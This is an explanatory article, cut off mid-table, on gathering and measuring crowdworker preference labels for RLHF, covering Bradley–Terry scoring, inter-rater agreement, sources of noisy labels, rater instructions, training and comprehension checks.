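# Collecting reliable preference labels from crowdworkers: instructions, attention checks, skip options and rewatching

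## What a preference label is and how its quality is measured

A preference label is a recorded judgement about which of two items is better. The items may be two chatbot answers to the same question, two summaries of one article or two short videos of a robot attempting a task. AI developers and researchers use these labels to train AI systems and to compare them. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The labels come from raters, most of them crowdworkers who do small paid tasks online.

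Developers use preferences when they cannot write a rule for what counts as a good output. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot, and asks which is better. Most people can pick one, but nobody has a correct answer to check their choice against, so the quality of preference labels is hard to measure. Anyone can correct a wrong label on a photograph of a cat by looking at it, but a surprising preference may be a mistake or simply what that person prefers.

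### From the screen to a row of data

Suppose a rater sees the question "How do I get candle wax out of a carpet?" Answer A gives three short steps. Answer B gives the same advice in four paragraphs, with a warning about scorching. The screen asks which answer is more helpful, and she clicks on A. The software then stores the question, the two answers and a label as one row, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write as (x, y₁, y₂, Z) in *How Humans Help LLMs*. The label Z is 1 if the rater preferred the first answer and 0 if she preferred the second. The row doesn't include how long she looked, whether she hesitated or what she took "helpful" to mean.

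In a well-known early example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave contractors a task description of one or two sentences, then several hundred to several thousand pairs of video clips to compare. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average. They could choose either clip, call the two equally good or skip the comparison. The database stored each judged pair with a weighting μ, which put all the weight on the chosen clip or, for a tie, half on each. Skipped pairs were left out.

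Many interfaces also ask how much better the preferred item is. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early RLHF work that has no midpoint, so the rater must favor one item. Before training, developers usually collapse these grades into "chosen" and "rejected", which removes the distinction between slight and strong preferences. Lambert also warns against reading "chosen" as "correct", because the label only means that the answer was judged better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

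### From rows to scores

Developers use the rows to fit a reward model, which gives any single output a score. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If items A and B have scores a and b, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1.39 gives 80%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* that scores fitted to separate sets of comparisons therefore do not share a scale.

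Fitting means adjusting the reward model until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under the formula. Christiano and colleagues do this by minimising the sum, over all stored pairs, of −μ(1) log P(clip 1 preferred) − μ(2) log P(clip 2 preferred). Another model then trains to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If raters' clicks favoured long answers by accident, that model will learn to write long answers.

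Public comparisons of finished models use the same formula. Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, ranks models by these votes, and its *FAQ* names Bradley–Terry as the rating system. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 1527 points and Gemini 4 Argon at 1520 for the week of 16 to 22 November 2026. On the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a seven-point lead means that voters would prefer Carbon about 51 times in 100. A small flaw in the votes could reverse such a close ranking.

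### Reliability and validity

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that labelling is measurement, and that researchers should check it as social scientists check any other measurement. Labels are reliable if repeating the labelling gives the same answers, and valid if they measure what the researchers meant to measure. If every rater picks the shorter answer in the candle-wax pair because it is quicker to read, the raters will agree with one another today and with themselves next week, so the labels will be reliable, but they will measure brevity instead of what the researchers meant to measure.

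Most research on labelling measures quality only by agreement between raters. Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects, most of whom calculated agreement. Several conceded that high agreement does not make labels correct, but they felt outsiders would not accept the data without it. Asking the same rater twice is much rarer. One interviewee was unsure it had ever been done, and 56 of the more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics, reported doing it.

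### Agreement between raters

Percentage agreement is the simplest measure. It compares every two raters who judged the same pair of items and gives the percentage of cases in which their answers matched. Some of those matches happen by chance. In a forced choice, where the rater must pick one of two items, two people answering at random agree half the time, and this rate changes with the number of possible answers. *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, by Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, cites an early text study in which raters picked the best of four texts, so chance agreement was 25%. Researchers and hired raters agreed on 38% of items in one task and 46% in another, which would be below chance if there were only two texts to choose from. The researchers agreed among themselves on only 60% of a small subset.

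Fleiss' kappa subtracts the luck:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each answer occurs overall. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If raters agree 68% of the time and choose left and right equally often, Pₑ is 50% and κ is 0.36. *MentalMARBERT* (2026), a paper on detecting mental health disorders in Arabic text, uses both κ and Krippendorff's alpha, α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is more flexible. *Rating Roulette* (2025) explains that it works with any number of raters, allows for missing answers and can give partial credit on ordered scales, so that "A much better" against "A slightly better" counts as a small disagreement. The two measures are almost equal on a large set of plain forced choices.

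For preference labels in particular, kappa depends heavily on how the answers are coded. In an invented example, raters compare a strong model with a weak one, agree on 85% of judgements and choose the strong model 90% of the time. If the answers are coded by model, the agreement expected by chance is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, and κ is 0.17. If the same answers are coded as "left" or "right", and the screens showed the models in random order, each answer occurs half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and κ is 0.70. Both figures are correct, but coding by model tests whether raters pick out the same few pairs that the weak model won, while coding by side also gives them credit for knowing which model is usually better. Two published kappas are therefore hard to compare unless both papers state how they coded the answers.

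Published values for preferences tend to be low. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, report 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, two collections of about 10,000 and 12,000 pairs of chatbot answers. (They use a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, the two-rater relative of Fleiss', which penalises large differences more than small ones.)

Raters can disagree with each other even when each is fairly consistent, so such figures should not be read as a count of careless people. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had raters score the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, and α between raters was only 0.373 for overall similarity. Yet when the same raters saw some pairs again, after a long gap and in reversed order, every new score was within one point of the old one. One point is a loose tolerance on a five-point scale,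 and the raters were judging similarity rather than preference.

### Self-consistency

Self-consistency is the share of repeated pairs (pairs shown twice to the same rater) on which the rater gives the same answer both times. Differences of taste between people do not lower it, because it compares each rater only with herself.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test of this kind, in which ten participants judged pairs of chatbot answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. A difference in this direction is expected, but the percentages imply groups of about 46 and 29 comparisons, so the 15-point gap could easily be chance. The researchers nonetheless judged the "slightly better" labels too unstable and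 tested their models only on the "much better" ones.

Self-consistency can also overstate label quality. A rater who always clicks the left-hand item scores 100% if the sides stay the same in the second showing, and 0% if they are swapped. A rater who remembers her first answer may repeat it, and one who misunderstood the task the first time will probably still misunderstand it the second time.

### Five sources of a poor label, and taste

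Random answering is choosing without regard to the items, because of haste, boredom or automation. Kaufmann and colleagues list fatigue, distraction and "satisficing" (settling for a quick answer that will do) as human causes familiar from survey research. They also describe "straightlining", the habit of clicking the same option whatever the screen shows.

A rater may work hard and still misread the task, for example by judging the robot on speed when the researchers want it to stay upright. This mistake is easy to make with robot videos because the rater may never have seen the task before.

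A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. The political scientist Philip Converse described the pattern in 1964, when he reported that people's answers on several political issues barely predicted their own later answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to preference labels in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* and say people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In the PRISM dataset, one rater scored the same two-line greeting 10, 50 and 100. Attentive people can also guess when the items contain too little information to decide, which Harvey and colleagues call impossibility.

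Other raters have something to weigh but no settled ranking, so they form a preference on the spot. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference. The result depends on what the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when an outcome is described as "90% survival" rather than "10% mortality", though the facts are identical. These labels still carry information. Ghafouri and colleagues allow that somebody who picks A over B in 75% of settings has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be defensible. They distinguish this from a non-attitude by whether the content gives the rater real considerations to balance, as a neutral answer to a contested question does and a routine greeting does not.

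The last source is that raters interpret the criterion differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. All three are following the instructions, unlike a rater who has misread the task. They will also give the same answers if asked again, so consistency checks will not detect the problem. There is a little direct evidence that these interpretations matter. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded each participant's stated reason for a choice, such as "more accurate" or "more concise", and tested whether shared reasons were associated with higher agreement. The association fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

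Two raters can look carefully, understand "helpful" in the same way and still disagree because one likes detail and the other does not. This is a difference in taste, and their labels record it correctly. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) makes a related distinction between systematic and random variation among raters, because a model can learn structure only from the systematic part.

Zhang and colleagues found opposing preferences in about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They read samples of these pairs, sorted the causes into ten categories and concluded that individual preferences explain the disagreements far more than rater error does. The most common cause was length. In one pair, the answers to a question about whether gold or silver makes the better gift were 356 and 53 words long. The study weakens the case for treating every minority label as noise. But Zhang and colleagues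 inferred the causes from the texts, and nearly any two chatbot answers differ in length or layout, so a reader could find a plausible reason even for a label chosen at random. The texts also don't show whether a rater who chose the short answer likes brevity or thinks that "helpful" means brief.

The table shows how each source would appear in the data. A golden question is a pair that looks ordinary, but the researchers know with near certainty which item is better.

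| Source | Same rater, repeated pair | Different raters | What helps to reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answering | Same answer about half the time | Agreement near 50% | Golden questions, repeated pairs |
| Misread task | Usually the same answer | Conflict with those who read it correctly | Golden questions, asking the rater to restate the task |
| Non-attitude | Answers vary without a pattern | Agreement near 50% | Repeated pairs, among raters known to be attentive |
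| Preference formed on the spot | Answers shift with wording, order or setting | Partial agreement | The same pair in a different wording or order |
| Different reading of the criterion | Same answer | Lasting disagreement | Asking raters what the criterion means to them |
| Taste | Same answer | Lasting disagreement | Disagreement that persists under one shared reading |

### A model of random answering

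Random answering is the easiest of these to put into a formula. In the model that Liu and colleagues use, a rater attends to a pair with some probability, here called θ, and otherwise flips a coin. If p is the share of attentive raters who prefer A, the share of all labels that favour A is

θp + (1 − θ)/2

Suppose attentive raters prefer A with probability p = 0.8, and a share θ = 0.7 of answers are attentive while the rest are coin flips. The observed rate for A is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.15 = 0.71. Two attentive raters would agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. Random answering lowers this to 0.71² + 0.29², or about 59%, and κ (with left and right equally common) drops from 0.36 to 0.18. The Bradley–Terry lead of A over B shrinks from 1.39 to 0.90. Since the coin is fair, A stays ahead, and enough labels will still show the correct order. The gap shrinks most on clear pairs. Even if every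 attentive rater prefers A, only 85% of labels will favour it. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance of a uniformly random answer in their reward model, which corresponds to θ = 0.9.

A rate of 71% could also arise if every rater pays attention and 71% of them prefer A. The observed rate and the expected agreement would be the same as before, so collecting more labels from new people on that pair cannot distinguish the two cases.

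Repeated pairs are a better measure of label quality, because attentive raters with settled tastes would repeat every answer. Liu and colleagues give expected self-consistency as ½ + θ(1 − δ)/2, where θ is the probability that a rater is attentive and δ measures how much attentive raters waver. With θ = 0.7 and no wavering, that is 85%. The formula allows for only one lapse per repeated pair. If attention can lapse separately at each showing, raters look carefully both times at only 49% of repeated pairs, and expected self-consistency falls to 74.5%. Fully attentive raters who waver with δ = 0.3 also reach 85% under the formula, so repeated pairs alone are not enough to distinguish inattention from preferences formed on the spot.

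Golden questions can detect inattention if it resembles a coin flip. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) also considers a model in which carelessness shrinks the perceived difference between the scores, so the probability of choosing A becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−θ(a − b))). With θ at 0.7, a rater chooses the favored response in the 80/20 pair 73% of the time, close to the coin-flip model's 71%. On a pair that attentive raters would split 99 to 1, she chooses it 96% of the time under this model and 84% under the coin-flip model. A rater who is careless in this way will therefore pass most golden questions, and her carelessness will mainly affect close pairs, which have no known answer to check her against.

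## Writing the instructions and training the raters

Before writing a question, researchers have to decide whether raters should apply a standard the designers have set, such as a company's rules on medical advice, or give their own views. In 2022, Röttger and colleagues named the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive. Prescriptive instructions discourage personal opinion so that all labels follow one standard, while descriptive instructions invite it so that the labels record how people differ.

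Whether raters apply a policy or report their own preference determines what counts as an error. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters choose the short answer in the candle-wax pair and 40 choose the longer one with the warning about scorching. If the raters were told to apply a company policy that requires safety warnings, the 60 labels are wrong, and the researchers should correct them or retrain the people who gave them. If the raters were told to pick the answer they would rather receive, the only errors are misclicks, and correcting the 60 labels would erase the preferences the researchers were trying to measure.

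### Extension, evidence or authority

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles for raters. In the first, extension, raters stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case. They should answer as they think the designers would, and the designers can overrule any answer they disagree with.

Raters can also supply evidence on questions that are not up to the designers, such as whether a cleaning method damages carpets or whether most people in a community would find a joke offensive. A designer who disagrees with this evidence has a reason to reconsider. Researchers need raters with relevant knowledge for questions of fact, and either people who know the community well or a representative sample of it for questions about its opinions.

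Under the third model, authority, the raters' decision gives designers a reason to act even if the designers think it is mistaken. Coyne compares such raters to a small legislature. A single crowdworker has no such standing, so the model requires a random or representative group and designers who have agreed to be bound by its decisions. One objection is that the designers hire the raters, write the questions and count the answers. Coyne replies that governments also create agencies and then let them operate independently. The reply works only if the company gives its raters the same independence, which it does not do if it drops them for giving unexpected answers.

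The questions in this table are Coyne's examples.

| Role of the rater | Question that suits it | When a label is wrong | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | "Which best fits company policy?" | The designers would have answered differently | Golden questions answered by the designers |
| Evidence about a fact | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | It conflicts with the fact | Expert answers, agreement between raters |
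| Evidence about a community | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | It misjudges what the community thinks | Comparison with a representative survey |
| Authority | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | The rater did not look or did not mean it | Whether the group represents the population |

Agreement between raters therefore means different things in different projects. The low kappas for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 would be alarming if the raters had been applying a company policy, but they are not a problem in a survey of tastes.

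The role also affects how researchers should combine labels. Suppose five raters judge a factual question independently and each has a 70% chance of being right (again an invented figure). Their majority vote will be right 84% of the time, so replacing the five labels with one makes sense. If instead 70% of a population prefers answer A, a majority vote records A and discards the fact that 30% do not. Coyne recommends keeping the percentage when the labels represent community opinion. Under the authority model, the choice depends on how to settle the dispute fairly, and majority rule is only a starting point.

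Coyne mainly advises splitting a broad question into parts and choosing a role for the raters of each part. People with the right knowledge could judge whether an answer is true, trained raters could judge whether it follows house style, and a representative group could judge how it handles a contested moral question. This makes errors easier to identify, but somebody must still decide how much each part counts towards "better", which is also a contested judgement.

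### What real instructions leave open

Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging clips of it, because a short clip makes little sense to someone who has never played. The contractors were told to choose the clip in which better things happened, counting only events they could see. For a four-legged robot called Ant, the researchers asked the contractors to prefer clips in which it stood upright. Ant learned more from these human labels than from labels that a program computed from the task's official score, which the researchers credit to the instruction about standing upright. The designers had passed on a useful piece of their judgement through the contractors' labels, which is extension in Coyne's sense.

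Chatbot instructions tend to have more and looser criteria. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI asked raters in 2022 to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and told them that truthfulness and harmlessness usually matter more than helpfulness. In borderline cases, raters were to consider which answer they would rather receive from an assistant helping them with the task. The instructions are otherwise prescriptive, but this test is descriptive, so each rater settles the hardest cases by personal taste and decides how much extra help makes up for a small inaccuracy.

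In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) wrote detailed rules for about 100 crowdworkers, none of whom had worked in robotics or reinforcement learning. Workers comparing clips of a two-legged robot had to prefer normal walking to stumbling, even if the stumbling robot got further. If both robots walked normally, the one that got further was better. If both stumbled, the better one had kept a normal posture for longer or got further. Before workers labelled clips of Atari games, the researchers asked them to play for at least ten minutes.

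Even these rules have gaps. The robot's stated goal includes minimising energy use, which a viewer cannot see. Christiano and colleagues removed a similar penalty from their robot tasks for this reason. In one driving task, raters first compare arrivals and collisions, then prefer the faster car if the speeds differ by more than 3 metres per second, then prefer a car that keeps to the target lane. They may call the clips equal if the speeds differ by less than 0.2 metres per second and the time in the lane is similar. If both cars keep to the lane and one is faster by 1 metre per second, no rule applies. A reader can find such gaps by inventing a few pairs of clips and applying the rules to them, which takes much less work than finding the gaps in thousands of labels.

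Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, deliberately let raters decide for themselves what "quality" meant when judging chatbot answers. The 33 raters, from a graduate computer science course, received an hour of interactive training. Leaving the criterion undefined suits a study of how people disagree, but in a dataset for training a chatbot it would mix differences in taste with different interpretations of "quality".

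### Judging the clip or judging the decision

"Better" can refer to what has happened so far or to how well things are going. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is about to hit the wall but has not yet touched it. In the second, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. Someone who counts only events in the clip should prefer the first, because it contains no damage, but Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would choose the second.

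They compare two rules. Partial return is the sum of the rewards collected during the clip. Regret measures how far the decisions in the clip fell short of the best possible ones. When every move has a certain result,

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

where V is the highest total reward still obtainable from a position.

In their experiments, a delivery van on a grid loses 1 point for each move along ordinary road, scores 0 for a move onto a square with a coin, and earns 50 points on arrival. Suppose the van starts six moves from its destination, so the best possible total is 45. Path A takes it three moves closer. Its partial return is −3 and the best finish from there is worth 48, for a total of 45 and a regret of 0. Path B crosses coin squares and ends seven moves from the destination. Its partial return is 0 and the best finish from there is worth 44, for a total of 44 and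 a regret of 1. Path B is therefore better by partial return but worse by regret.

Most methods for training reward models assume that raters choose according to partial return, but Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's actual choices better. Developers could change the formula to match those choices. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to get raters to answer as the formula assumes, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*.

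### Three ways to influence raters

In all these experiments, participants first learned the rules and rewards by driving the vehicle themselves. The researchers therefore knew the goal and could calculate which path each rule favoured. They compared the labels with those of a control group that had not been influenced towards either rule.

In the first experiment, one group saw each path's partial return on the screen and another saw its regret. Neither group was told to use the figure. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site, and each judged 35 to 50 pairs. This is a proof of concept rather than a practical method, since a project that could calculate these figures would not need raters.

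In the second experiment, participants from Prolific, another site that recruits people for studies, learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised on three paths with feedback. They judged six pairs without guidance, learned the rule, and judged six more with feedback. After a warning against the rival rule, they judged six final practice pairs. Each person then judged 50 pairs in the main task and received $7.50. People who did not have to learn a rule took about half as long, so the researchers paid $3.75 in the next experiment, which taught no rule.

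The third experiment changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The partial return wording was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the regret wording was "Which path reflects better decision-making?" A follow-up to the training experiment taught people a rule in the delivery game, then had them label paths in a different game with a spaceship and new rewards.

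The table gives the share of labels that matched the target rule.

| Change | Target rule | Raters (changed / control) | Control group | Changed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Figure on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
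| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Six of the eight changes moved labels towards the target by a statistically significant amount, all except the question about decision-making and the transfer of regret training to the spaceship game. But the tests treat every label as independent, even though most groups had only nine or ten labelers. One unusual person could shift a group by several points, so the ten-point effect of the new question is much less certain than the gains of more than twenty points.

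Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the failed transfer to fatigue. On seven-point scales, people with regret training found it harder to focus than people with partial-return training (2.4 against 1.2, where 7 is very difficult) and rated themselves worse at working out the quantity (4.6 against 6.0). Regret is harder to calculate, and participants had to learn a second game straight after the lesson. But the control group's choices already matched regret 72.9% of the time, so training had less room to improve them, and either explanation fits the results. Training did carry over for partial return, the simpler rule, so the experiment does not show that trained habits are confined to one task.

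The researchers also tried new questions in a version of the delivery game with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so a good decision could end badly. Asking about decision-making lowered the match with regret from 65.9% to 61.2%, though not significantly. Another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to draw attention to outcomes, but by a different measure of fit it shifted answers significantly towards regret. Even specialists find it hard to predict how a question's wording will affect answers. The researchers had chosen the questions for the original game by drafting candidates and voting on them, but a small pilot with real raters would have been a better guide.

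### Better labels or steered ones?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want to change how people express a goal without changing the goal itself. Their experiments plausibly did this, because every group learned the same rewards and most of the changes helped the reward model recover them. Models trained on the influenced labels usually led to near-optimal driving more often than models trained on the control labels. The main exception was training raters in partial return, which gave poor results. The researchers attribute this partly to having too few pairs in which one path ended early, and performance improved when they added 50 artificial pairs of that kind.

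Outside an experiment, nobody knows the true rewards, so nobody can confirm that the rule expresses them well. After the training experiment, people who had learned the regret rule rated their agreement with it 6.3 out of 7, while those who had learned partial return rated theirs 4.2, close to the middle of the scale. Yet both groups followed their rule on about 75% of pairs. People will apply a rule they only half accept, so a closer match with the rule is not evidence that the labels are closer to what people want.

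In the main task, the trained groups judged which path had the highest "score so far" or the highest "biggest possible final score". They weren't asked which path they preferred, so their answers measure how well they had learned a calculation. This is a fair use of raters when the designers know what they want and need many people to apply it. It doesn't work for finding out what people value, because the designers would mistake the answer they taught the raters for a finding.

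It may be better to use the method to ask raters more than one question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that winning a lottery is better than losing one, although buying the ticket was a poor decision. A project could collect labels for outcomes and decisions under separate names, instead of steering all raters towards one meaning of "better".

### Examples and practice

Worked examples can serve some of the same purposes without teaching raters a formula. In *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024) developed training for people who compare AI-generated videos. Many researchers ask colleagues or students to rate videos with little preparation. In a survey of 89 papers on video generation, the team found only eight that trained such raters with instructions or examples.

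Their protocol breaks each criterion into two or three aspects, each with an example and an explanation of the right judgement. "Video quality", for instance, covers how realistic and how attractive a video looks. Raters must stick closely to these definitions for the four criteria the team calls objective, but may interpret the other two, ethical robustness and overall preference, in their own way. One screen thus combines prescriptive and descriptive questions, with the difference made explicit.

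The researchers compared five untrained and five trained laboratory-recruited raters on 2,000 pairs of videos. The trained raters agreed with each other more than the untrained raters did on every criterion, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Criterion | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Video quality | 0.224 | 0.339 |
| Consistency over time | 0.178 | 0.288 |
| Natural motion | 0.164 | 0.321 |
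| Match with the text prompt | 0.145 | 0.236 |
| Ethical robustness | 0.055 | 0.107 |
| Overall preference | 0.195 | 0.284 |

The study also compared laboratory raters with Mechanical Turk workers on 200 of the pairs. The workers had received the same training as the trained laboratory raters. On how well the videos matched the prompt, agreement with the workers had an alpha of 0.069 for untrained laboratory raters and 0.327 for trained ones. The trained raters and the workers also ranked the five video generators in the same order, while the untrained raters ranked them differently.

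The improvement is consistent, but groups of five are small, and alphas around 0.3 still indicate a lot of disagreement. The Mechanical Turk workers are also not an independent standard, because they had studied the same examples. The last row of the table is the hardest to interpret, because trained raters also agreed more on which video they preferred, a question that requires no training. They may have watched more carefully. They may also have adopted the designers' idea of a good video, which would make their answers more uniform but less reflective of their own preferences.

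Yuan and colleagues measured accuracy instead of agreement. Experts labelled 300 clips from a simulated driving task in which a car turns left at a junction. Crowdworkers then worked under three conditions: with the task description alone, with five expert-labelled examples and an analysis of each, or with the examples and a filter. The filter compared workers' answers with a small set of expert answers and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. The researchers also checked labels as they came in and revised the task description when problems recurred.

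Each addition raised accuracy significantly, and the final labels agreed with the experts 98% of the time. Some of that agreement comes from the filter, which removed people who disagreed with the experts. The task was also unusually clear. The rules ranked arrival and collisions above speed, so a careful viewer could work out most answers. The result is good evidence that examples help people apply a definite rule, but it doesn't show that five examples would bring raters to 98% on a word like "helpful", on which experts themselves differ.

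### Does disagreement follow the pair or the question?

If some pairs are hard to judge, better instructions will not help much with them, so researchers should find those pairs and treat them separately. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this idea with 720 pairs of chatbot answers from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. Two people judged each pair in two formats at different times, once by scoring each answer alone from 1 to 5 and once by comparing the two answers and saying how much better the preferred one was.

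Overall agreement was similar in the two formats. When Dsouza and Kovatchev converted the separate scores into preferences, the two raters agreed on 54% of pairs (kappa 0.38), against 59% (kappa 0.40) in the direct comparison. This study therefore gives little support to the common belief that comparisons produce more reliable labels. The same person's preferences in the two formats matched only 60% of the time.

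The gap between the two raters in one format was only weakly correlated (0.2) with the gap in the other. Raters differed by three points or more on about 10% of scores and 13% of comparisons. The overlap between these two groups was 0.25, where 1 would mean they were identical and unrelated groups of that size would overlap by about 0.1. The researchers conclude that disagreement depends more on how they ask the question than on the particular pair.

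The data don't establish that conclusion, because chance could produce a similar pattern. In a hypothetical case where 40% of pairs are difficult and two raters clash on a difficult pair 30% of the time, researchers would flag 12% of pairs in each round. If they repeated the same question, only 30% of the flagged pairs would produce another clash, even though the difficulty lay entirely in the pairs. A second round in the same format would have shown how much overlap to expect. The study does provide evidence against lasting differences in taste as the main cause of large gaps, since the same two people judged each pair both times and such differences should have made them clash both times.

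The study also compares "choices of annotators", by which it means humans and language models. The models agreed with one another more than the humans did, which may reflect shared biases. This comparison does not show whether students, crowdworkers and experts would disagree about the same pairs.

### Testing whether raters understood

A comprehension test checks whether raters understand the task, unlike an attention check, which tests whether they are looking. Knox and colleagues used one to decide whose labels to keep. They recruited 143 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, each with at least 100 completed tasks and an approval rating of at least 99%. After learning the delivery game and labelling 40 to 50 pairs, participants answered seven questions about it, including what happens when the van runs into a sheep (the episode ends, with a penalty) and whether hitting a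 roadblock is ever a good choice (it sometimes is).

Correct answers earned one point and partly correct answers earned half a point. Knox and colleagues removed the 58 people who scored below 4.5 out of 7. They chose this threshold by looking at the distribution of scores and weighing high standards against the need for data. They then removed another 35 people who had at least once preferred a path that hit a sheep to one that did not. The remaining 50 people supplied 1,812 preferences on 1,245 different pairs.

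The filters removed 65% of a group with near-perfect approval ratings, so a good record on the site did not guarantee that a person had understood this task. Passing the quiz was not enough either, since 35 of the 85 people who passed then failed the sheep rule. Some may have misunderstood the game in a way that the quiz missed, and others may have clicked carelessly.

Because the sheep rule removes a rater for choosing the collision even once, it gets harsher the more sheep pairs she sees. In an invented example, a rater who attends to 70% of items and flips a coin on the rest will choose the collision on 15% of sheep pairs. She has a 15% chance of removal after one such pair and a 56% chance after five. A careful rater who slips on only 2% of pairs still has a 10% chance of removal after five. Researchers who use such a rule should show everyone the same number of test pairs, or set a limit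 on the error rate instead.

In the later training and question experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues always ended with a sheep pair and again combined this rule with a quiz. They removed 19 of 49 participants in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the question experiment. In the training experiment, 1 of the 11 people who learned the regret rule failed, compared with 9 of 19 in each of the other two groups. The regret lesson may have taught people more about the game, though the groups are small. Because the researchers replaced everyone who failed, the percentages in the earlier table describe only people who had understood the game.

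Knox and colleagues gave the quiz after the labelling, so they had already collected a full set of labels from everyone who failed. A project could give the quiz first and let people reread the instructions before a second attempt. The questions should cover the rules of the task and what the researchers are asking. In a descriptive task, they must not test whether the rater reaches the expected preference, because removing people who fail would remove opinions the researchers set out to collect.

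### Rewriting a vague instruction

Suppose researchers want a simulated robot to walk to the right, and their draft instruction is "Which clip is better?" Raters could judge the clips by speed, balance, grace or camera angle. Each revision of this invented instruction addresses a problem from the studies above.

The researchers first state the goal and ask raters to judge by the researchers' standard, not their own: "The robot's job is to walk to the right without falling. Choose the clip in which it does this job better." With these instructions, most raters will ignore grace and camera angle, but they still have to guess whether a quick robot that falls is better than a slow one that doesn't.

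The researchers rank the criteria: "A robot that stays on its feet is better than one that falls, however far each one gets. If both stay up, or both fall, choose the one that gets further." They leave out energy use because raters can't see it in a clip.

A clip may also end just as the robot starts to topple. A rater who counts only visible events would say the robot has not fallen. The researchers want to discourage toppling, so they add: "If the robot is clearly about to fall when the clip ends, count that as a fall."

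They then write examples, including a difficult one in which Robot A covers four metres but is toppling at the end, while Robot B covers one metre and stays upright. They mark B as better and explain the choice by referring to the order of the criteria. For the comprehension quiz, they write a different case, in which Robot A walks two metres and falls while Robot B stands still throughout. The correct answer under the rules is again B.

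The researchers do not want that answer. Labels that follow this rule would reward a robot for never taking a step, and careful raters would supply them with excellent agreement. So they change the instruction again before anyone starts work:

"The robot's job is to walk to the right without falling. A robot that walks and stays on its feet is better than one that falls or makes no progress. If both succeed, or both fail, choose the one that gets further to the right. If a robot is clearly about to fall when the clip ends, count that as a fall."

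Robot A now wins the quiz case, because both robots fail and A gets further. A few people outside the team should try this version on real clips and explain their choices aloud, since they may read "makes no progress" differently from the people who wrote it.

If the researchers wanted to know which walk people find more natural, they would have to remove most of these rules. They could ask "Which robot walks more naturally, in your opinion?", explain how to play the clips and record an answer, and leave out examples that show which walk to prefer.

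## Choosing the answer options: forced choice, tie or skip

Some pairs are hard to judge even with clear instructions. In the robot example above, two clips may show walks of almost the same length, or one clip may freeze halfway. The answer options affect what researchers learn from such a pair.

### What each answer means

In a forced choice, researchers usually tell raters to guess if they are unsure. Other formats add a tie option, a skip option or both, and some ask how much better the preferred item is.

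| Answer | What the rater records | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
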